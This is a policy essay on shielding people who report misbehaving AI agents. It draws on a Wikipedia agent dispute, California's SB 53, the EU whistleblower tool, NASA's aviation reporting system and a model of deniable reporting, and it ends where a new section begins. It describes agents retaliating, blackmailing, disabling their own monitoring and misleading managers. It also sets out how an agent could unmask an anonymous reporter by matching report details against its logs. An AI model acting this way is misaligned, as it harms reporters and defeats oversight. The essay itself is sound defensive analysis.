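Molly White, a longtime Wikipedia editor, prefers to discuss disputes on Wikipedia itself, partly because others can follow them there. But she says in *Wikipedia FAQ* that people use supposed concerns about the encyclopedia as an excuse to harass her. Community Signal's *The Cost of Being a Prominent Woman on Wikipedia* describes an editor whose harassment began within about a month of her joining, after a vandal realized she was a woman. She responded by writing more biographies of women, so abuse doesn't always silence people. Still, someone who checks new articles for an hour in the evening has little reason to put up with harassment. Agents could make it worse because, as Lebleu told Reporters' Lab, an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day".

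Wikipedia could keep these volunteers' identities private and still tell an agent what it is accused of. SecretSpectre could have reported TomWikiAssist privately to an administrator, who would have checked the edits and posted the warning and the evidence. The agent would have had the same chance to answer without learning who reported it, since its edits were already public and whether it had approval did not depend on who noticed. Whoever opens a noticeboard discussion about an editor must currently leave a notice on that editor's talk page, so the administrator would have to do this too.

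This works less well when the evidence is a person's account. If an editor says that an agent sent her a threatening email, the operator can hardly respond without knowing which email, and that usually reveals who received it. Private flags would also hide volunteers who make careless accusations. Anyone can see on a public page that an editor is wrong half the time, but administrators would have to keep count of private flags. They would also have to read every suspicion, including the many that an ordinary editor can now settle with a standard warning. A confidential intermediary can take on some of this work, as in aviation, but it needs staff.

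### Appeal or retaliation?

Retaliation includes acting against someone to reverse their decision, and every appeal also aims to reverse a decision. Following the proper procedure doesn't show that an act is an appeal rather than retaliation. In Ercole's model, for example, hospital colleagues cause harm through formal complaints and incident reports.

An appeal works by giving a reviewer a reason to change something, while retaliation works by making life worse for the person who made the report or decision. One test is whether the act would still have a point if the person it names didn't mind it at all. A request to review a block would, because the reviewer might still agree with it, but a threat would not.

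Outsiders can't observe what an agent is aiming at, so a workable test has to rely on things they can check:

- Does the act go to someone who can grant what it asks for, in a place where the person it names can answer?
- Does it ask for a remedy that fits the alleged wrong?
- Does it keep to conduct in the dispute that others can verify?
- Does it end with a ruling, or do new complaints about the same matter follow?

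An act that meets all four criteria is an appeal and deserves a hearing, even if it turns out to be mistaken. An act that attacks someone's character or private life, or that continues after a ruling, is retaliation even if it follows the correct procedure. Other public criticism shouldn't be punished, but nobody has to give it a hearing.

Wikipedia already holds people to a similar standard. In 2026 it banned its co-founder, Larry Sanger, after he proposed a project to change how articles represent different viewpoints. Britta Gustafson, an editor who wrote about the ban for Techdirt, says that Sanger got into trouble for how he pursued the project, which included recruiting his followers to help, and that the proposal itself was no offence.

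TomWikiAssist's complaint does fairly well on this test. The agent asked for an uninvolved editor to take the matter to the noticeboard, where Gurkubondinn could have replied and where editors can deal with misconduct. All three accusations concerned recent behaviour in the dispute, and the agent made them once. The insult was easy to verify, but the objection to questions about the operator was weaker. The agent had already named him, and editors who approve bots need to know who is responsible for them, though they don't need a LinkedIn account. An uninvolved editor could have sorted this out fairly quickly. Closing the talk page straight after the complaint may have been justified on other grounds, but it made a legitimate complaint look like the offence. Wikipedia accepts private requests for review from blocked users who have lost access to their talk pages, so the agent or Jacobs could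 still have asked for the block to be lifted.

It shouldn't matter for this purpose that the complaint came from an AI. In a discussion among editors about how to deal with agents, one pointed out that they would have to treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way. A test based only on the act doesn't require anyone to find out whether a person or an agent did it.

The blog posts belong in the middle category. The agent published both on a site it controlled, for readers who could not change the block, and asked for no remedy in either. *Being Flagged* is polite to SecretSpectre but states as fact that SecretSpectre had not checked the citations, which the agent could not have known from a standard warning. *The Interrogation* describes Gurkubondinn as hostile and, as The Wikipedian points out, omits the conduct complaint, so a reader can't tell what happened just before the talk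 page closed. But both posts discuss only what the editors did in the dispute. The matplotlib agent's post attacked a maintainer's character and motives, so it counts as retaliation.

*Tom's Notes* (tom-assistant, 2026), the blog's front page, describes a rule that every post must wait at least 24 to 48 hours before publication, to prevent reactive posting. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent followed this rule before it posted about the block. The delay may have kept the tone mild, but it could not have produced the missing complaint, because nobody else had to read the draft.

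The test judges acts one at a time, so an agent could file a separate, courteous complaint about each of fifty editors, and every one might pass. The editors would still have to answer them all. Wikipedia could require a person to adopt each complaint and answer for it, which would bring back some of the effort that used to limit complaints. *The Lives of Bots*, Geiger's chapter in *Critical Point of View* (edited by Lovink and Tkacz), describes a precedent. When editors kept deleting a nomination statement that a bot had posted, the bot's operator put the statement back under his own account and defended it himself. Jacobs could have done the same with the conduct complaint, under a pseudonym if he preferred. The requirement would not stop an operator willing to sign fifty complaints to harass editors, but it would give administrators a person to hold responsible.

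## Laws that require anonymous channels for reports about AI

Shambaugh and the Wikipedia editors were volunteers, and nobody was required to give them a private way to complain about an agent. Some employees of AI companies now have a legal right to one. California requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and the European Union runs its own anonymous inbox.

Both respond to what employers can do to their staff. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about confidentiality agreements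 that kept them from voicing concerns. The signatories added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

A company has power over an employee because it pays her, holds her shares and writes her contract. An AI agent has no such power of its own, but it may have access to the systems managers use to exercise theirs.

### California's channel for safety staff

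California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous channel. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She may also use it to report that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

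The company must then update her every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, this duty does not apply to the accused person, but the exception does not expressly forbid the company from briefing them.

SB 53 entitles only a small group of "covered employees" to the anonymous channel: those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

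The risk must also be catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law would probably not help the employee who caught the purchasing agent inventing quotes, even if she worked for a large AI developer.

SB 53 covers some misconduct by models. It treats a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Extortion by a model without meaningful human oversight can also be part of a catastrophic risk, but only at the same scale of harm. An agent blackmailing one researcher into dropping a report would, on its own, fall far short of that scale.

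The worker protections have been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. From January 2027, the state's Attorney General must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the employee reports his office has reviewed. SB 53 requires no such summary of reports that stay inside a company, so outsiders will have little way to tell whether the internal channels work.

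Congress may also replace parts of SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports on the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. According to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, the act would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the original draft with her, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. SB 53's anonymous channel is in California's Labor Code, separate from the law's safety rules, so it might survive even if federal rules replaced the rest.

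### The European inbox

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened its reporting tool in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, the tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of these models or of other AI systems the office supervises. They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. They can then follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their name.

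According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the EU AI Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, advised on the channel's policies. It calls the framework promising but cannot verify how well the protections work.

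Other complainants have to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, whether they use the general complaints tool or the separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. In the separate channel, the accused provider can see the file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the case.

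Until August 2026, the AI Office's promise of confidentiality was the main protection for people reporting breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Since 2 August, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered those reports. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces the sentence in the Act that applies the Directive to reports of infringements and the people who make them. The AI Office also began enforcing the Act on 2 August, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the whistleblower tool among the Office's means of monitoring companies.

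The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up internal reporting channels. Each channel must keep the reporter's identity confidential and prevent unauthorised staff from accessing it. The confidentiality requirement also covers any information from which someone could deduce her identity "directly or indirectly", so removing her name from a document but leaving her job title might not be enough.

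The Directive does not guarantee anonymity, however. It lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Anonymous reporters who are later identified still qualify for protection against retaliation. An authority can disclose a reporter's name where the law requires it for an official investigation or court case, for example so that the accused can defend themselves. The authority must normally warn the reporter first.

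In a guide for whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch warn that several countries have not fully implemented the Directive and that some authorities do not accept anonymous reports. They also consider it unclear whether the law protects someone who reports a risk that arises only from a developer's internal use of a model. This uncertainty matters here because an agent with access to staff email and personnel files is usually one the company uses internally.

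### The bill in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labor committee. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

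The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. This is a wider group than SB 53 covers. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point to gaps that could leave out evaluators contracted to test models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 could therefore go unprotected by the bill.

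### An insider the laws did not foresee

Security rules have long dealt with insiders, people who misuse access that their organisation gave them. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that AI models in US government agencies now fit this description, yet most official definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel". Their evidence of misconduct comes mainly from controlled tests, and they caution that models may not behave the same way in ordinary use. But a model's access to files and staff depends on how an organisation has set it up, regardless of how the model uses that access.

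Whistleblower laws have a similar gap. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating. The Directive defines retaliation by its cause and effect, without specifying who commits it, and its examples include intimidation, harassment and damage to someone's reputation on social media. An attack like the one on Shambaugh would fit those examples if it followed a protected report at work. But the Directive's penalties apply to people and organisations. An agent is neither, so a court would have to hold the company responsible for what its agent did.

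That is easiest when the agent acts through a manager. Suppose a safety researcher reports that an internal agent has been disabling its own monitoring. The agent also drafts performance summaries, and writes a misleading one about her. Her manager, who doesn't know about the report, passes her over for promotion. Under the Directive, she has to show that she reported and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and whoever made the decision must prove that it had justified grounds, which would be hard to do with a misleading summary.

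The researcher would find it harder to prove her case in California. In effect, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision, even though the manager had never heard of it. The agent's logs might contain the only evidence that it did. If she succeeded, the company would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

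A threat from an unfamiliar email address is even harder to remedy, because there is no promotion to restore or dismissal to reverse. SB 53 lets a court order temporary measures, and the court must consider the chilling effect on other employees when it decides. A judge might tell the company to disconnect the agent, but the researcher would first need to link the message to the company, and by then the threat might have worked.

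Anonymity and confidentiality work the same way whether a person or an agent wants to retaliate. If the company never receives the researcher's name, neither a manager nor an agent can look it up in the report. If it does have her name, the Directive forbids disclosure to anyone except authorised staff, and an agent is not staff. The company might argue that its agent is merely a tool that an authorised investigator uses, like a word processor. That argument is reasonable for a program that stores nothing and can't contact anyone, but much weaker for an agent that keeps notes between sessions and sends email. Regulators could settle the matter by issuing guidance that treats any such agent as a recipient of what it reads.

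The EU tool is also outside the company, so an agent with access to every internal system still can't open the AI Office's inbox. But the agent might notice someone using the tool. Koivula and Koch advise whistleblowers to avoid work devices, which an employer may monitor, and to photograph evidence with a personal device because the company might detect a screenshot. They had human employers in mind, but an agent that can search the same monitoring records could easily check every employee's activity.

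California's monthly updates and quarterly briefings make a report harder to suppress, because silencing one compliance officer achieves little once the whole board knows about it. But they also produce messages, slides and minutes. If the agent could search a mailbox containing the monthly updates, it would get the same kind of feedback that helped it in the example with five possible reporters, only more slowly.

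### Leaving the accused out of the briefing

SB 53's exception for accused officers doesn't cover an accused agent, which is not an officer and has no right to a briefing. An officer usually learns about a report because somebody sends it to him or talks to him, so the company can take him off the distribution list and ask the others to keep quiet. An agent that can search company email can find the briefing without anybody sending it, and may even have drafted the slides. To keep the briefing from the agent, the company has to restrict what the agent can open, which is a separate technical task.

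The company also has to decide which agents to exclude. An officer is one person, but a developer may run hundreds of agents on the same model, some with shared notes. If the report concerns a mistake in one agent's instructions, excluding that agent may be enough. If it concerns a tendency of the model to deceive people, the company has reason to exclude every agent that runs on it. Staff would then have to prepare the briefing by hand or with a different model, which would be inconvenient at a company that uses its own model for most office work.

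An agent is easier to exclude than an officer in other ways. A company can log every file an agent opens, but it can't log private conversations between directors. If the agent sees the report, the company can delete the agent's stored notes, whereas an officer who has read a name will remember it.

Leaving an officer out is also less fair to him, because he has a career to lose and may have a good explanation. The Directive gives accused people and companies the right to be heard and to see their file. An agent has no such right, but its company does. If the company's lawyers upload the file to the accused agent and ask for a summary, the agent sees everything the investigators kept from it.

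Investigators may still need information from the agent. In the purchasing case, they could ask it to account for every order from the past quarter without saying which one an employee had questioned. Checking the answers would take longer, but the request would reveal less about the report.

SB 53's exception takes effect when somebody accuses an officer. If a company waited for an accusation before blocking an agent from the compliance folder, the sudden loss of access would suggest that someone had reported the agent. Permanently barring all agents from the folder avoids this, but it also means compliance staff can never use an agent with those files, even for the many reports that have nothing to do with AI.

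### What investigators lose without a name

Companies that run hotlines for employers generally find that investigators confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones. Many anonymous reporters never return to answer questions. People with weaker evidence may be more inclined to withhold their names, and so may people with strong evidence against someone powerful, so the gap between the two shares does not measure the effect of anonymity. It is more useful to compare anonymous reports with what the same people would have done if they had been required to give their names.

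A made-up example shows how far the two comparisons can differ. Suppose 100 employees are willing to report anonymously, and 60 of their reports are true. Investigators can confirm 30 of the true ones from the report alone, but need an answer from the reporter to confirm the other 30. They never confirm a false report.

If all 100 reporters signed their reports and 90% answered questions, investigators would confirm 57 reports. If the reports were anonymous and nobody could reply, investigators would confirm 30. If a third of the anonymous reporters answered questions through an inbox, investigators would confirm 40, recovering 10 of the 27 confirmations lost to anonymity.

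However, some of the 100 would stay silent if they had to sign. Let $s$ be the share who would still report, and assume that it is the same for true and false reports. A channel that required names would then confirm $57s$ reports, which is more than the anonymous inbox only if

$$57s > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad s > 0.70.$$

If half of them stayed silent, the named channel would confirm about 28 reports, compared with the inbox's 40. The named channel would still look better by confirmation rate, at 57% against 40%, because the rate leaves out the people who stayed silent. A company that judged its channels by that rate alone would close the inbox, even though it uncovered more wrongdoing.

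Without any way to reply, anonymous reporting does better than requiring names only if fewer than about 53% of people would sign. With the inbox, that threshold rises to 70%. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but a channel that lets people answer weakens the case for requiring names.

SB 53 requires monthly updates to an anonymous employee, so the company needs some way to reach her, but the law does not expressly require a way for her to answer questions. The EU tool allows communication in both directions. Each answer can narrow down who wrote it, however. If an investigator asks what somebody said in a meeting of four people, a detailed answer leaves at most a handful of candidates.

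An agent that could write to the reporter from the company's side of the inbox could threaten her without knowing who she is, and it would need only one attempt, as it would if it had her name. It could also pose as an investigator and ask questions designed to identify her. The AI Office's inbox is much less exposed to a company's agent because the company doesn't run it. The European Union's Directive lets companies hire an outside party to run their internal channels, which would keep the inbox off the company's own systems, provided that the outside party didn't forward every message to a mailbox the agent could read.

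## The aviation reporting system that keeps names from the regulator

American aviation has relied on an outside party of this kind for fifty years. Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a pilot who makes a mistake or notices a hazard can report it to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency. NASA removes her name and passes the safety information to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can fine her or suspend her licence. NASA is the intake, and the FAA, as the decider, normally doesn't learn who reported.

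### Why the FAA's own programme failed

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

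In spring 1975, the FAA set up a programme for pilots to report incidents directly to it. The reporting form promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days, with some exceptions. According to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the programme went six months without receiving a report.

Pilots had reasons to doubt the promise. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces part of their distrust to an earlier study of near collisions, which was supposed to be cooperative. People who had supplied information for it believed that the FAA had withheld the data from them and manipulated or omitted some of it. Under the new programme, pilots were to report their own mistakes to the same agency. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the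 reports.

NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers in California were already studying human error in flight. It agreed to take over, and the ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. To win the support of pilots' and controllers' organisations, the designers also agreed to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the database. The rule on aircraft models has evidently loosened since, because NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* mentions a search for particular faults on the Boeing 737.

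### One report from start to finish

Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance, descends below her assigned altitude, notices and climbs back. Nobody is hurt. She reports the mistake on a form, online or on paper. The top part, the identification strip, holds her name and contact details, and the rest holds her account.

NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If the report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with her name still on it. It also sends accident reports, with names, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. If an air traffic controller has reported the same descent, the analysts combine the two reports into one record.

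An analyst may then call the pilot to clarify her account. In 1979, according to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. Analysts may not check her account with anyone else. Reynard, who directed the system when he wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, explains there that its mandate forbids this and that it has no resources for investigations. The ban also protects the pilot, since a call to her co-pilot would reveal that somebody had reported the flight.

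After any call, NASA sends the stamped strip back to the pilot and keeps no copy. She can prove that she reported, and NASA can no longer contact her or tell anyone who she is. The analyst replaces the names of people and companies with neutral terms and often changes airport names to "ZZZ". After a final check, the record enters the database and NASA destroys the original. The public can read only a selection, which AOPA put at about 7% of all reports in 2018.

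### What the pilot gets in return

A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, except for information about crimes and accidents. The FAA may still learn of the descent from another source, such as radar, and find that the pilot broke a rule. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will then impose no fine or suspension if all of the following hold:

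- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the case involves no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unqualified or incompetent to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Reynard thought that a reporting system might succeed without this waiver of penalties, but not without the ban on using reports for enforcement.

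The waiver was once much broader. If anyone filed a report on time, everyone involved in the incident escaped punishment, and the FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He told Congress that it had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't or couldn't ask NASA in time.

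Under the compromise they reached, the waiver covers only the person who files a report, and that person has to prove they filed it. This made enforcement easier. It also closed a leak, because the FAA no longer needed to ask NASA whether somebody had reported a particular flight.

### The record and its price

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, up from about 400 in the early days. The FAA stated in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Linda Connell had made the same claim to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, when she was the system's director and the total passed one million.

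These statements come from the agencies that run and pay for the system, and they cover only leaks by NASA. If a co-pilot reads a published account and recognises the flight, NASA may never find out. The flow of reports is better evidence that pilots feel safe, because they would have little reason to keep reporting if colleagues were getting into trouble. Not all of them are seeking the waiver, since AOPA reported in 2018 that about 42% of reports did not involve broken rules.

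The drawback of this confidentiality is that investigators cannot go back and ask a pilot what she saw if a later accident makes her report look important, because NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original. NASA also does not verify what reporters tell it, as it warns users in *ASRS Database Online*.

The reports also can't show how often something happens. FAA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events. If pilots report 10% of 1,000 altitude mistakes one year and 30% of 500 the next, the number of reports rises from 100 to 150 even though the number of mistakes halves.

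The FAA also has to give up some cases. If a pilot deliberately breaks a rule and her report is the only evidence, the FAA can't act against her unless the violation was a crime or caused an accident. Bond's 1979 proposal would have kept this protection. He objected to the waiver, which blocked penalties even when the FAA had learned of a violation from another source.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but it can alert the people who can, and it seldom needs to name the reporter to do so. When mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert dazzled passing pilots, NASA issued an alert based on their reports. The plant eventually repositioned the mirrors, without anyone needing to know which pilots had complained.

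### Proposals to copy it for AI

Several proposals would build something similar for AI. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends a voluntary national hub modelled partly on the ASRS. Contributors could give their names to the hub's staff and stay anonymous to everyone else. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a similar hub that would cover events that were likely to cause harm as well as those that did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report.

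*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the opposite approach. AI providers would notify a government agency that would also help change their safety procedures, so the same body would receive reports and decide how to respond. This gets information quickly to someone who can act on it. But Reynard warned that people who must report tend to do so superficially when they doubt how the authorities will use their reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations, and argues that without that separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

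A compromise proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reporting mandatory for deaths and other severe events, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. This split resembles the ASRS's distinction between accidents and incidents.

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists what members would report, including cases where an AI system gets into someone else's computers without permission. Members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange, according to Cybersecurity Dive,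 and 30 days to publish preliminary findings.

SAFE adopts only part of the aviation model. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a commentary on the draft, points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA to hold the data and no legal immunity for those who report. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot who once filed an ASRS report says he trusted NASA because it had no enforcement power and no commercial stake. SAFE, by contrast, would bring together companies that build, sell and use AI.

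Under the draft, companies would also preserve far more than NASA keeps. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* lists nine categories of evidence, including the prompts people typed, the commands an agent ran and the points where a human gave approval. Engineers need this material to work out what went wrong, but a prompt or an approval can identify an employee just as her name would.

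The US government is designing a process for AI developers to report incidents to federal officials. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the process. If reports go directly to officials who can penalise the sender, the process will share the main weakness of the FAA's 1975 programme.

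SAFE and the government's process both rely on companies to report, whereas the ASRS takes reports from individuals. An employee whose managers don't want to report an agent would still need a hub like the one ARI proposes.

### An agent that can check its own logs

Most people who write to NASA describe their own mistakes. Reynard found human errors, often freely confessed, in more than 70% of reports. The FAA, whose penalties they fear, may not know the event happened. But someone who reports an AI agent is describing the agent's conduct, and the agent may have a minute-by-minute log of it, including who else was involved. Removing the reporter's name does little to protect them if the remaining details match only one entry in that log.

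NASA lets anyone download up to 10,000 public records at a time, and in May 2026 it asked for comments from users who process the files with automated scripts. If an AI hub published its reports the same way, an agent could compare every report with its own history.

Suppose the purchasing agent invented quotes for 48 orders last year, four a month. Three employees handled each order, and nobody handled more than one, so 144 people could have noticed. One of them reports it. As in the example with five possible reporters, the agent gains 30 if it silences her. Targeting someone at random therefore benefits the agent only if it loses less from the attempt than 30 divided by the number of candidates.

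| Details in the published report | People who fit | An attempt pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotes, last year | 144 | 0.2 |
| The month | 12 | 2.5 |
| The month and the goods ordered | 3 | 10 |
| The month, the goods and the reporter's role | 1 | 30 |

None of these versions contains a name. A careful editor could remove the names of the employee, the company and the supplier, and still reveal who she is by mentioning that she approved an order for office chairs in October.

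Leaving out the company's name helps if other companies use similar agents, but not if the company built the agent only for itself. If ten companies each had an order that fitted the description equally well, with three witnesses at each, the agent's three candidates would have only a one-in-ten chance of including the reporter. The agent would then gain from an attempt only if the downside were less than 1.

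An intermediary for AI reports would therefore have to remove more than NASA does. It could give the year instead of the month and write "supplies" instead of "chairs." It would need to omit the employee's role, the prompts and the command records from the public version. NASA publishes reporters' own accounts, but the intermediary would do better to summarize them, because writing style can identify people. During the call-back, staff could ask the employee how many others saw the order. Asking the company would be risky because the agent might read the question.

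If only two people witnessed the act, no wording of the report will protect them from an agent that recognises the act. The intermediary could hold the report until similar ones arrive from elsewhere, then publish a single finding about the model. The wait might be long, and for some reports no similar ones would ever arrive.

Delay also helps protect reporters when the intermediary has to alert the employer. If the agent loses its authority to place orders the day after someone questions an invoice, it can easily guess who complained without seeing a published report. The intermediary could send its alerts at the end of each quarter and date each problem only by quarter. That would leave 36 possible reporters instead of 12, but the agent might invent quotes for another dozen orders in the meantime. This may be acceptable for purchase orders, but if an agent is disabling safety equipment,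 the intermediary would have to warn someone at once and accept the greater risk to the reporter.

The old FAA practice of asking whether a report existed would be especially dangerous here. If a hub offered companies the same service, perhaps so that they could claim leniency, and the agent could use it, the agent could ask about each of its 48 orders until it found the reported one, which would lead it to three people. The hub should give the proof of filing only to the reporter, as NASA does, and preferably through a personal device, since a receipt in her work mailbox would expose her.

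An AI hub could lose less evidence than NASA does by destroying the original report. A pilot's account may be the only description of what happened in the cockpit, but the invented quotes would still be in the company's records. An auditor told only to check last year's orders could find them without speaking to the employee. This works only if the company keeps complete logs that the agent cannot alter. It also works better for invented quotes, which an auditor can check with suppliers, than for a threat made in an unrecorded conversation.

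## A factory survey that made complaints deniable

A company that audits its purchasing agent only after a complaint reveals that somebody complained, even if it never releases a name. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this problem with three people. The agent, here a human such as a corrupt official, may misbehave. The monitor (the reporter) sees what the agent does and can report it. The principal (the decider) receives the monitor's message and chooses whether to intervene.

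The official never sees the monitor's message. But he does see whether an intervention follows, and he can punish her afterwards.

### Acting without a report

Suppose an official's clerk reports him in 10% of months, and a report leads to an inspection 80% of the time. If inspectors never come without a report, an inspection proves that she reported. But suppose they also come in 20% of the months when she doesn't report. Over 100 months, her 10 reports lead to 8 inspections, and the other 90 months bring 18 more. Since 8 of the 26 inspections follow a report, the chance that she reported, given an inspection, is about 31%.

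She now has plausible deniability, meaning that the available evidence does not show whether she reported. The odds that a report preceded an inspection are

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.80}{0.20} = \frac{4}{9}.$$

The decider controls only the second fraction, the ratio of the two inspection rates. Inspecting 40% of the time after a report and 10% of the time when there is no report would give the clerk the same protection.

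The ratio also determines how often the official has to carry out a threat. He can warn the clerk that he will punish her if inspectors come. If inspections follow only reports, the warning keeps her quiet, no inspectors come, and he never has to punish her. If inspectors sometimes come without a report, he has to punish a clerk who kept quiet, or his threat stops being credible.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel give an example with numbers. An intervention costs a corrupt official 10, and each unit of harm he does to the monitor costs him 20. The monitor values an intervention against him at 4 if she reported him and at 1 if she didn't. Let $a$ be the chance of intervention after a report, $b$ the chance after silence, and $r$ the harm he threatens. She reports if

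$$a(4 - r) \geq b(1 - r).$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, he has to threaten slightly more than 5 to silence her. Less frequent interventions would save him 6 on average, but he would lose an average of 20 by carrying out the threat after one silence in five, so he does better to let her report. If $b$ were only 0.01, a threat of just over 4 would silence her, saving him 7.9 on average and losing him only about 0.8. He would therefore make the threat, and a decider who almost never acts without a report would not receive one.

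Misconduct earns this official 5, so a 50% chance of intervention is just enough to deter him. With these numbers, the decider in the model does best to intervene after half of all reports and about 5% of silences. Ignoring half of the reports lets the decider keep the ratio low with fewer needless interventions. But a government that did this might look as if it were protecting corrupt officials, so it may prefer to act on every report and accept more needless interventions.

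They advise starting with little enforcement and lowering the ratio between the inspection rates for reports and for silences until people are willing to complain. The decider should then raise both rates in proportion. Inspectors might start by checking 20% of reports and 5% of silences, then move to 40% and 10%, and later to 80% and 20%. Each step makes misconduct riskier without making an inspection stronger evidence that someone reported.

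Scaling up this way also helps the decider measure misconduct. A complaint rate alone is almost useless for this, because a department with no complaints may have honest officials or monitors who are too afraid to report. But in the model, reporting changes only when conduct changes, as long as the ratio stays the same. If doubling both rates cuts the share of officials with complaints from 10% to 6%, at least 4% of all officials have stopped misbehaving. This holds even if some monitors lie, but only after everyone has adjusted to the new rates.

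The decider has to keep inspecting people nobody has accused, which is hard to justify when budgets are tight. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the noise earlier, when somebody records the monitor's answer. The decider then never has the true answer and can simply act on the record.

### Asking garment workers about their supervisors

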